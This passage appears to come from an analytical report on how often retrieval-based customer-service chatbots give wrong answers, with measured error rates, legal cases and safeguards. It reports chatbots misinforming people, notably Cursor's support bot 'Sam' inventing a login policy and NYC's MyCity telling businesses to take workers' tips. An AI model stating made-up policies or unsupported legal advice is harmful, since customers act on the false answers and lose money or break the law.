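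Another reply was wrong only for some people. Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, the chatbot began with a flat no. Repayment applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a person with other income might owe the money. The reply later recommended checking the threshold, so a grader who read all of it might pass it even though it would mislead a customer who stopped after the first line.

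LITRG judged accuracy on its tax questions to be below 90% but gave no rate, and it tested far fewer questions than the government had. Both results can be right, because tax questions may be harder than average. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot's sources exclude the tax authority's manuals, so they may lack some of the detail.

An average also counts all errors equally. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes a test by The Times that asked about tax-free childcare for someone whose income was rising from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot replied that the person would stay eligible and that no upper limit affected them. In fact, the scheme excludes people whose adjusted income is over £100,000. This person could still qualify, but anyone who relied on the answer and then earned slightly more could lose the benefit. The article points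 out that a score of 90% doesn't show whether the remaining failures involve trivial questions or ones about benefits, visas and tax.

The same article quotes Ian Murray, the responsible minister, as calling the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context". That may be true, but a fair test would give the same questions to helpline staff, who can ask about the caller's circumstances or pass a difficult case to someone else. When the government published its pilot results, GOV.UK Chat could not hand a user to an employee, so its containment rate would have been 100% even if its answers were wrong.

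### Vetted sources and web search

Measurements from live systems rarely separate questions that the documents cover from those they don't. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) did so with prototypes at Japan's National Cancer Center, in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*. They wrote 62 questions in Japanese of the sort that patients and their families ask. The centre's information website, which medical professionals write and review, covered 31 of them. The other 31 were on subjects raised on a public question site, and the researchers confirmed that the centre's website did not cover them.

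The researchers built a chatbot that searched the centre's website, another that used the top Google results, and a third with no retrieval, each in a GPT-4 and a GPT-3.5 version. They prompted every chatbot to say when it didn't know the answer. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect facts or unsubstantiated claims, or if it could cause medical harm, even when its wording was tentative.

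| Chatbot | Covered questions answered | Hallucinations among these | Uncovered questions answered | Hallucinations among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted website, GPT-4 | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | 0 |
| Vetted website, GPT-3.5 | 30 of 31 | 2 | 0 of 31 | 0 |
| Google results, GPT-4 | 14 of 31 | 2 | 16 of 31 | 6 |
| Google results, GPT-3.5 | 28 of 31 | 3 | 22 of 31 | 11 |
| No retrieval, GPT-4 | 31 of 31 | 12 | 31 of 31 | 11 |
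| No retrieval, GPT-3.5 | 31 of 31 | 15 | 31 of 31 | 10 |

Nishisako and colleagues give hallucination rates as shares of all questions, including those that a chatbot declined. On uncovered questions, the rate was 19% for GPT-4 with Google and 35% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The Google version's rate was lower because web search made it decline more of these questions. When it did answer, it hallucinated 38% of the time, slightly more often than the version without retrieval, so there is no sign that web search made its answers more reliable.

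Some of those errors probably came from the pages that Google returned, which the researchers did not vet. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, the Google chatbots recommended turkey tail, a claim the researchers classed as lacking medical evidence. A reply like this may be faithful to its source, in which case it would not be a hallucination under LinkedIn's definition.

The chatbot with vetted sources and GPT-4 made no errors, but it declined 9 of the 31 questions that its website covered. The GPT-3.5 version declined one. Switching to GPT-4 therefore removed two hallucinations but also lost six answers without hallucinations. By the rule of three, 22 answers without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 13%, so the result is encouraging but far from proof that the true rate is zero.

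Both versions declined every question the website didn't cover, while DeclineCraft's models fell far short of that. The website may have had nothing similar to what was asked about, such as the best mushroom or a hospital in one district of Sapporo, whereas DeclineCraft's wiki had many items similar to the missing one.

The study's abstract describes two clinicians reviewing the answers independently, but according to the methods section, one author reviewed them all and consulted a physician about ambiguous cases. The researchers acknowledge that a single reviewer may have misclassified some answers. The models they tested were already old when the study appeared.

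### An outside audit from 2024

The best-known outside audit of commercial RAG products, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), tested tools for lawyers, who are expected to check what they read. The researchers ran the tests in 2024, so the results are dated. They wrote more than 200 legal questions designed to expose weaknesses, registered them in advance so that they could not change them after seeing the answers, and graded the replies by hand. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

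LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) lists the audit's error rates as 17% for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the study, put the rate for Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, at more than 17%. Retrieval from a professional legal database therefore reduced errors but did not come close to eliminating them.

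Magesh and colleagues rated only 65% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 42% of Westlaw's as accurate. The hallucination rate leaves out some of the failures, because about 18% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 25% of Westlaw's were neither accurate nor hallucinated.

The products tested changed while the study was in circulation. infoDOCKET (2024), a news site for librarians, recorded a statement by Thomson Reuters on 24 May 2024. A version of the study dated 30 May 2024 then added Westlaw's AI tool, which had about twice the error rate of the others. The vendors have since updated their products, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study's criticisms seem to concern older versions. The study's figures can't be used as error rates for late 2026, but its design, with outside graders and questions fixed in advance, is still stronger than that of most vendors'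 own tests.

### The survey of withdrawn chatbots

A much larger figure, 74%, has circulated in the press. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) reports a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries, carried out on 12 May 2026. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, conducted the research and produced the article, and Stacker reviewed and distributed it.

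The 74% is the share of companies that had ever shut down or rolled back an AI agent in customer communications. The headline wrongly presents it as a share of chatbots. A company counts once whether it withdrew one agent briefly or all of them permanently. The average respondent ran AI on 3.3 channels, such as web chat, email and telephone. If rollbacks were independent and equally likely on each channel, a chance of about one in three per channel would be enough for 74% of companies to have had at least one.

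The article does not quote the survey question, so readers can't tell whether undoing a minor software update counted as a rollback. The survey also doesn't measure false answers. The leading cause named most often, by 31%, was the exposure of customers' personal data, which is a different kind of failure. A company could also withdraw an agent because it was unreliable, unpopular or too expensive, or keep one running for years without noticing that it misstated the refund policy.

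Companies that described their safeguards as fully mature were more likely to report a rollback, with 81% doing so. Sinch suggests that better monitoring reveals failures that other companies miss. That is plausible, but these companies may also run more agents, or may have improved their safeguards because of an earlier failure. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it gives no reason to think that safeguards cause failures. Technical managers reported rollbacks more often than business managers (77% against 69%), which suggests that some respondents didn't know their own company's record.

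Sinch also has an interest in the article's main recommendation, because it sells communications infrastructure and the article presents satisfaction with that infrastructure as the best predictor of success with AI. This claim rests on a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and respondents' confidence in their AI deployment, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But the article also warns that confident companies do not have fewer failures, so the correlation does not show that satisfaction predicts success. The survey is reasonable evidence that many companies have had to withdraw an agent at some point, but it provides no evidence about how often chatbots give wrong answers.

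### The rates side by side

The table leaves out the survey for that reason, along with LinkedIn's self-service rates.

| System | Rate | What counted as a failure | Denominator | Date | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, plain RAG | 5.3% | Any factual claim not attributable to the retrieved articles | Replies in repeated runs of 100 conversations | Published 2026 | GPT-4.1 |
| LinkedIn, full system | Under 0.1% | As above | As above | Published 2026 | GPT-4.1 |
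| LinkedIn, full system | 12.2% | Not addressing every part of the question | As above | Published 2026 | GPT-4.1 |
| GOV.UK Chat | 10% | Not meeting all the standards of published guidance | Answers; sample not stated | Published March 2026 | Experts and automatic tools |
| Cancer prototype, vetted website, GPT-4 | 0% | Invented, incorrect, unsubstantiated or potentially harmful content | 22 answers to covered questions | Tested 2024 | One author, with a physician for unclear cases |
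| Cancer prototype, Google results, GPT-4 | 38% | As above | 16 answers to uncovered questions | Tested 2024 | As above |
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | Incorrect information, or a source that doesn't support the claim | More than 200 legal questions | Tested 2024 | Researchers, by hand |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | As above | As above | Tested 2024 | As above |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because the definitions alone can reverse a comparison. LinkedIn's full system, at under 0.1%, looks at least a hundred times more reliable than GOV.UK Chat, at 10%. But GOV.UK Chat's figure also includes incomplete answers. If LinkedIn's did too, its failure rate would be at least 12.2%, slightly higher than GOV.UK Chat's. Neither comparison shows which system is better, because the questions and graders also differ.

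The mix of questions affects error rates just as much. LinkedIn replayed ordinary support conversations, but Magesh and colleagues chose questions to expose weaknesses, so the legal tools they tested would probably have had lower error rates on routine work. The cancer prototype that used Google hallucinated in 2 of its 14 answers to covered questions and 6 of its 16 answers to uncovered ones, so its overall rate depends on how many of each kind the researchers included. A company's rate likewise depends on how often its customers ask about things its documents don't cover, which none of the published figures measure.

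## Documented failures and the legal response

Three public cases show what happens to people who act on a chatbot's wrong answer and how people discover that it was wrong, which error rates don't show. The cases involve an airline, a software company and a city government.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, and booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto the same day. The chatbot gave the 90-day limit and told customers to complete the airline's refund application form. Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim the fare after travelling, so the call apparently did not correct the chatbot's answer.

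Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November, a day before the return flight. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the bereavement page. The two sides could not agree, and Moffatt brought a claim for C$880.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its site.

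To succeed on the legal ground of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that the duty arose from the commercial relationship and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. On reliance, Air Canada said the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

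Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. By Rivers's own itemised figures, the damages should have been C$670.88, but two addition errors in the decision each lowered Moffatt's damages by C$10.

The decision in the Air Canada case does not describe how the chatbot worked, so press reports that treat the case as an AI hallucination, as many do, are making an inference. Goldman (2025), for example, mentions it in *A customer support AI went rogue* as an earlier instance of "hallucinating AI chatbots". The chat took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still gave replies that employees had written in advance. A prewritten reply would also fit the employee's remark that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

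If employees wrote the reply, the error was in the company's own text, which may have kept part of an older refund rule. A better language model would not have prevented that error. If a language model generated the reply, it may have misinterpreted a passage or fabricated the deadline. The public evidence doesn't show which happened, though the date makes a prewritten reply somewhat more likely.

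### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, switching between devices logged out some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere. Those who contacted support received an email from "Sam" describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. As Goldman reported, the policy did not exist and Sam was an AI program.

Users compared experiences on the forums Reddit and Hacker News, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy", and said customers could use Cursor on several machines. According to eWeek, he blamed "a front-line AI support bot".

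Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that the company then refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies to support emails. The company also fixed the logouts, which seem to have come from a race condition (a bug that depends on the order of events) that created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

This looks like a case of missing knowledge. The company was still investigating the bug, so its support documents almost certainly didn't explain it. The chatbot should have said that the cause was unknown and passed the report to an engineer. The invented policy may have delayed the repair, since customers who believed the logouts were intentional had no reason to report a fault.

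The AI program almost certainly produced a false policy, because the company confirmed it. It is less clear what the program had in its prompt. Truell mentioned a recent change to session security, and if the prompt included a note about that change, the program could have misread it instead of inventing the policy from nothing.

The error became public quickly because many customers had the same problem at once and used the same forums. They could not have disproved the policy by reading Cursor's website, since a new policy might not have been published yet, so it took a statement from the company to disprove it.

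### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. It is the only one of the three chatbots whose operator published an outline of the design. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024) lists the model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, run on Microsoft's cloud service. The chatbot produced replies "with references" based on city content about business services. The Mayor's Office's launch announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, promised trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages. The chatbot is very probably a RAG system, although neither document uses the term.

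In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. The table lists some of the wrong answers in The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC* (2026), a reprint of that investigation. The last row comes from Entrepreneur's own test.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
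| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
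| Is there any limit on residential rents? | No | Yes, for many rent-stabilised homes |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour |

The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but it gave the wrong answer to all ten staff members who asked the same question. If their attempts were independent, this result would imply with 95% confidence that the chatbot got the question wrong at least 74% of the time (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). That figure applies only to this question at that time.

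The answer about tips gives the best clue to what went wrong with New York City's chatbot. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces it in full. The chatbot cited a city page on payroll and tip reporting, correctly described the duty to report tips, and then concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips". The page did not address whether employers may take tips. The chatbot seems to have retrieved a passage that used relevant words but covered a different subject, and the model drew a conclusion that the passage didn't support. It is unknown whether the search missed a better page or the city had none.

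Other errors probably had other causes. The outdated minimum wage answer could have come from an old page or the model's training. The chatbot also wrote that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash, which is a premise denial.

### The city's response

New York City kept the chatbot online after the investigation, the Associated Press reported (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. A spokesperson for the city's technology office said the chatbot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers".

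The city also strengthened its warnings. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes a new notice telling visitors to check every answer and not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The city had added the notice to the web page, apparently without making the chatbot's replies consistent with it.

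At a September 2024 council hearing, Matthew Fraser, New York City's chief technology officer, said the city had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its MyCity chatbot and added controls for questions outside the chatbot's scope. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said that people had received inaccurate information about starting a business as recently as the previous week (transcript in citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024).

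Fraser also said that the city had reviewed every time anyone had asked the questions in the press reports, and that cases beyond those reported were rare. This could mean that the chatbot usually answered these questions correctly, or that few other people had asked them. The review may also have missed older conversations, because the city said on the chatbot's page in March 2024 that it would delete data within 30 days, except for its reviews to improve answers.

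In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. He planned to close it to help reduce a $12 billion budget gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city had taken it down by 4 February. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the earlier investigation and suggested that closing the chatbot could save money.

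### Why public cases don't give an error rate

The number of failures that become public depends on how many replies a chatbot gives (N), the share that are wrong (h), and the share of wrong replies that someone notices and publicises (d):

expected public cases = N × h × d

A single public case is compatible with almost any error rate. Suppose one in 1,000 wrong replies becomes public. A chatbot that gives a million replies and gets 0.1% of them wrong would then produce one public case on average, the same as a chatbot that gives 10,000 replies and gets 10% wrong. For Air Canada and Cursor, there are no public figures for the number of replies, the error rate or the share of wrong replies that become public. A company with no public cases may have an accurate chatbot, few customers, or customers who never found out that an answer was wrong.

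The share of errors that become public also depends on the kind of error. Moffatt discovered the mistake because the chatbot had promised money that the airline then refused to pay. If the chatbot had said that Air Canada had no bereavement discount, Moffatt might have bought full-price tickets and never learned otherwise. News reports therefore probably underrepresent omissions and false denials of a benefit. Even an error that a customer notices may not be worth pursuing. Moffatt won C$812.02 fifteen months after the chat, and the case depended on a screenshot.

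Journalists' tests can catch errors that users might not notice, but their questions aren't a random sample of what users ask. The Markup concentrated on legal duties, where mistakes would do the most harm. This is a good way to find out whether a chatbot makes serious errors, but not how common they are.

The city was in a better position to measure the chatbot's error rate. In citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), Fraser confirmed that the city collected data on the questions people asked, the accuracy of the answers and the number of people served. It could have estimated the rate from a random sample of conversations, using a clear definition of an error.

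### How far Moffatt reaches

Moffatt is a minor decision from a tribunal that Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares to Ontario's small claims court. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* puts the limit on such claims at C$5,000. Rivers decided the case on written evidence. Moffatt was unrepresented, and an employee argued for the airline. The ruling does not bind courts in Canada or elsewhere, though a judge may find its reasoning persuasive.

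The law that Rivers applied has more authority than the ruling. The five-part test comes from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision about statements made to a job applicant. In *Moffatt*, Rivers extended it by treating a chatbot's reply like any other statement on a company's website. That step doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so the uncertainty about Air Canada's technology doesn't weaken it.

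The ruling also doesn't make a company liable for every false reply. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, and Rivers did not say what care would have been enough. A company that tested its chatbot, monitored its answers and corrected known errors could argue that it had taken reasonable care, an argument that does not appear in the decision. An error that the company knew about and left online would be harder to defend.

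A customer must also have relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Moffatt could show both, because Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full price for a last-minute flight, and the airline had given a price for the discounted fare. A Cursor user who believed the invented policy and spent an hour looking for another product would have much less to claim.

### Whether disclaimers protect a company

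A clear warning that a chatbot may be wrong could help a company most by making it harder for a customer to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. The Moffatt decision did not address this. It mentions a link to the policy in the chat, but no warning. Air Canada did argue that terms in its tariff (its contract with passengers) protected it, but Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof because the airline never supplied the relevant text. A company that submitted a clearly worded term as evidence might do better.

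Companies still have some grounds to doubt that a notice telling customers to confirm each answer on another page would protect them, because Rivers saw no reason to expect Moffatt to double-check. A company could argue that the notice makes it reasonable to expect customers to check. Much would then depend on how prominent the notice was and what else the company had told customers about the chatbot.

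New York City's warning about its MyCity chatbot conflicted with its promotion of the chatbot as a source of trusted information on complying with regulations and avoiding fines. In March 2024 the city stated on the chatbot's page that it would provide "official NYC Business information", and warned in a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect content. Users were supposed to verify answers through links, but The Markup found that the chatbot often left them out. By January 2026 visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. This would be better evidence that they had seen a warning, but it would not help them identify the wrong answers.

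A disclaimer also does not help people who never saw it. If a restaurant owner had followed MyCity's advice, the waiters would have lost their tips without having agreed to any terms, and the owner would have broken the law whatever the notice said. The warning might only have protected the city from the owner's complaint.

### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for automated customer service on 20 October 2026, eight months after the city closed its own chatbot. The Mamdani administration calls the rule the first of its kind in the country. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, it would cover telephone menus as well as AI chatbots. It would be a deceptive trade practice for a business not to tell consumers clearly at the start that they are not dealing with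 a person.

The proposal would also require businesses to give customers the option of talking to a person, Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*, adds that businesses would have to do this quickly when a chatbot could not do what the customer asked. A "doom loop" is a conversation in which the system keeps sending the customer back to the same unhelpful menus or replies.

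According to Sundaram, automated systems would have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner". They would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions, or responding with irrelevant or incorrect information. Sundaram's summary does not make clear whether one incorrect reply would break the rule or only a pattern of them. Any chatbot that answers enough questions will eventually get one wrong, and under a strict reading every such error could be a violation. A looser reading would mainly catch systems that trap customers.

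Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, justified the proposal by saying that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI would make this worse. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) notes that the department cited new research by Protect Borrowers, which campaigns on household debt, and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy. Protect Borrowers supports restrictions on these systems, which is a reason to examine how the researchers chose their cases.

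Judging by the three failures, the proposal would probably deal better with some problems than with others. With disclosure, Cursor's customers would have known that Sam was not a person and might have questioned the policy sooner. Cursor itself adopted a version of this remedy when it began labelling AI replies. A right to reach an employee would have given customers someone to ask, although how well such hand-offs work is a separate matter.

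Neither measure would have helped Moffatt much, since he had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer and had already spoken to an employee without learning that it was wrong. The provision on incorrect information matters most for a customer in that position. It could also make enforcement depend less on individual claims. Few people would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, but a regulator can examine a chatbot that has given the same wrong answer to many customers.

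The proposal could also lead companies to make their chatbots more cautious, because it would penalise incorrect replies. Companies that want few conversations to reach employees would still have a reason to let their chatbots guess. Whether the penalties outweighed that reason would depend on how often the department detected wrong answers and how heavily it penalised them.

Davy (2026), in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, still described the rule as a proposal on 4 November. Companies with customers across the United States also face a deadline in California, which will require a way to reach a human in 2027, as Farrington (2026) reported in *NYC Proposes Rule To End AI Chatbot Doom Loops*. The law firm WilmerHale expects New York to enforce consumer law more strictly in general. Its *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published on 17 November, attributes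 this to more money and staff for the department and to the approach Levine brought from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency.

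## Tests of automatic safeguards

An automatic safeguard can act before the model writes its answer, while it writes, or after it finishes but before the customer sees it. Researchers have tested all three kinds, mostly with small open models and public question sets. Every safeguard let some errors through, and most also blocked or damaged good answers.

### Checking whether the passages suffice

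Joren and colleagues used a large model to judge whether retrieved passages were sufficient to answer a question. If they aren't, the software can search again or decline without calling the model that writes replies. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, built a check called RINSE that needs much less computation, typically taking 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. A company can keep using RINSE when it changes the model that writes replies, whereas it would lose the benefit of having trained the old model to abstain.

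RINSE adds up three scores. For the first, it cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match for each piece in the passages, so a part of the question that no passage covers lowers the score. For the second, a small question-answering model measures how strongly it prefers some stretch of text to the option "no answer". For the third, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question and the five best passages together, and RINSE compares its internal activity with the pattern typical of sufficient passages. The total is

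s(q, E) = Σ [h_r(q, E) − c_r(|E|) − μ_r] / σ_r

where h_r is the raw score from reader r for question q and passages E, and c_r corrects for the number of passages. The mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, both taken from training data, put the three scores on the same scale.

To test the check, Chen and colleagues paired sufficient passages with similar but insufficient ones. For example, the question "When was Parasite's director born?" needs one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, every passage is still relevant, but the prompt no longer contains the answer. RINSE gave the sufficient side the higher score in 83.7% of pairs on average across six datasets, where chance is 50%. The best earlier method scored 74.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4% when asked directly whether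 the passages were sufficient. However, it could only answer yes or no, which produced many ties, and each tie counted as half. When the passages came from real search engines, the gap was much smaller (81.3% against 80.0%).

A badly designed test can make a weak check look excellent. In one dataset, counting the passages in each set ranked sufficient sets above insufficient ones 89.1% of the time, because the insufficient sets were usually smaller. In another, counting the words that a question shared with its passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, but did little better than chance when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. A company should test a check with unanswerable questions on topics its documents cover, such as a question about a fare that the documents mention without giving its price.

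Good ranking also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer, but the models still answered 63.6% of such questions on average. When RINSE decided which questions reached the models, this fell to 51.1%, but the share of answerable questions they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. In the earlier worked example, 19 of 100 questions reached the model without the necessary passage. A safeguard with these effects would prevent about 2.4 unsupported answers in those 100 questions and lose about 6.3 supported ones. If the unsupported answers are wrong and the supported ones right, the safeguard is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

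The strongest evidence for checking the passages comes from a dataset of invented news events, which no model could have learned about in training. A company's own rules are more like these events than like general knowledge. On this dataset, four methods that relied on a generated answer, for example by measuring the model's confidence in it, scored between 50.3% and 52.0%, barely above chance, while RINSE scored 77.3%.

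### Answering, asking or declining

Sometimes the passages are complete, but the answer depends on a fact that only the customer knows. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system retrieves the correct rule, which requires two years of service, and says yes, although the person has worked there for only fourteen months. Declining to answer would also be a poor response, because the system could settle the matter by asking how long the person has worked there.

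Baidya therefore built a system that chooses between answering, asking and declining. One version applies these rules in order:

1. If the retrieved passages differ greatly from one another, ask.
2. If the best passage matches the question poorly and the passages contain few of its important words, decline.
3. If the question seems vague, for instance because it is very short or contains an unexplained pronoun, ask.
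4. If a separate model call judges the question unanswerable, decline.
5. If that call judges that a detail is missing, ask.
6. Otherwise, answer.

The first rule measures difference by comparing embeddings, which is a weakness with company documents. Two passages on unrelated subjects look like a conflict, while an old and a new refund policy that differ only in the deadline look almost identical.

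The test used 900 questions from sources including government policies and confidentiality agreements. Each of the three actions was correct for a third of the questions, so a system choosing at random would be right about 33% of the time.

| Version | Correct action | Hallucination rate | Asked when it should | Declined when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 34.0% | 42.7% | 2.0% | 26.0% |
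| RAG with better search | 34.0% | 51.7% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| RAG with the six rules | 38.0% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 13.3% |

Better search raised the hallucination rate, probably because it found more plausible text for questions that the system shouldn't have answered. The rules helped mainly by making the system ask more often. Even with the rules, the system performed close to chance overall and declined only about one in eight of the questions it should have declined.

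Baidya then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to choose the action. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the rules. It declined 58.1% of the questions it should have declined. In the abstract, Baidya also credits this model with cutting hallucinations to 33.8%, but in the results that figure is for the rules.

The improvement is probably overstated. The trained model had a different test set, and each question came with a list of missing details, which Baidya's method left empty whenever the correct action was to answer. If the test questions were prepared the same way, as the paper's description suggests, the list partly revealed the correct action. A live chatbot would have to work out for itself what was missing. Accuracy also fell from 78.4% on single questions to 25.6% on questions within a longer conversation.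 Baidya attributes this to a 512-token input limit, which often cut off the earlier turns. A longer limit may fix this, but the method as tested did worst on longer conversations, which make up most of customer service.

### Copying text from the sources

Software can force parts of an answer to match the documents word for word as the model writes it. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, designed for fields like aircraft maintenance, where paraphrasing an approved procedure can make it invalid.

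The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts a quotation. The software then finds every token that would continue a word-for-word stretch of a retrieved passage. It replaces the model's score l(v) for each possible next token v with

l′(v) = l(v) if v continues the copied text or closes the bracket, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ means a probability of zero. If the model has copied "within 90" and the only passage with those words continues "days of the death", the next token can only be "days" or a closing bracket. After the bracket, the model writes freely again.

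Across four sets of questions and three open models, between 98.1% and 100% of the quotations matched a passage exactly. The few failures seem to have occurred when the model merged the opening bracket and the next letter into one token, which the software didn't recognise. When models received only an instruction to quote, between 37.1% and 96.4% of the quotations matched exactly. In one example, a passage described a test open to "anyone irrespective of experience", but the model quoted it as "anyone in the general public".

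On the longest documents, the method took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 for ordinary quoting. It had mixed effects on whether the quoted text was the right answer. With Mistral Nemo, the share of exact answers rose from 30.9% to 41.5% on medical questions but fell from 29.9% to 26.0% on aerospace questions with distracting passages.

An exact quotation can still support a false answer, because the model chooses what to quote and writes the words around it. For example, if a passage boundary separated Air Canada's list of exclusions from its heading, a chatbot could quote the list exactly but wrongly say that the airline accepts "requests for bereavement consideration after travel has been completed".

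### Checking each claim

A groundedness check splits the chatbot's finished answer into factual claims, finds the most relevant source text for each, and uses a model to estimate the probability that the source supports the claim. Claims that score below a chosen threshold count as unsupported. The company can then block the whole answer or edit the unsupported claims.

Low error rates for single claims can become high ones for answers. In the best system tested in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), 1.5% of claims about the European Union's data protection law were hallucinated, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one. If a share p of claims is wrong and errors are independent, the share of answers with an error is

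1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

where m is the number of claims per answer. With p at 1.5%, an answer with 15 claims has about a 20% chance of containing an error. False alarms add up in the same way. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of sound claims would flag nearly 10% of sound answers with ten claims each.

Some checkers raise false alarms because they compare the answer only with the documents. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of legal chatbots, describes a checker that flagged a template letter containing a person's name and email address, apparently because it did not use the earlier conversation. A customer-service checker needs the conversation as well as the documents, or it will flag order numbers and dates that customers have supplied.

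In the same study, hallucinations appeared in 60% of chats with the plain chatbot, 56.7% when its answers went through an editing step, and 50% when they went through a fact-checking step. All the published percentages fit a sample of 30 chats. If that was the sample size, fact-checking reduced the number of chats with hallucinations from 18 to 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

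### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Editing an answer keeps more of it than blocking does, but can introduce new problems. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three kinds of edit using RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked every unsupported stretch of text.

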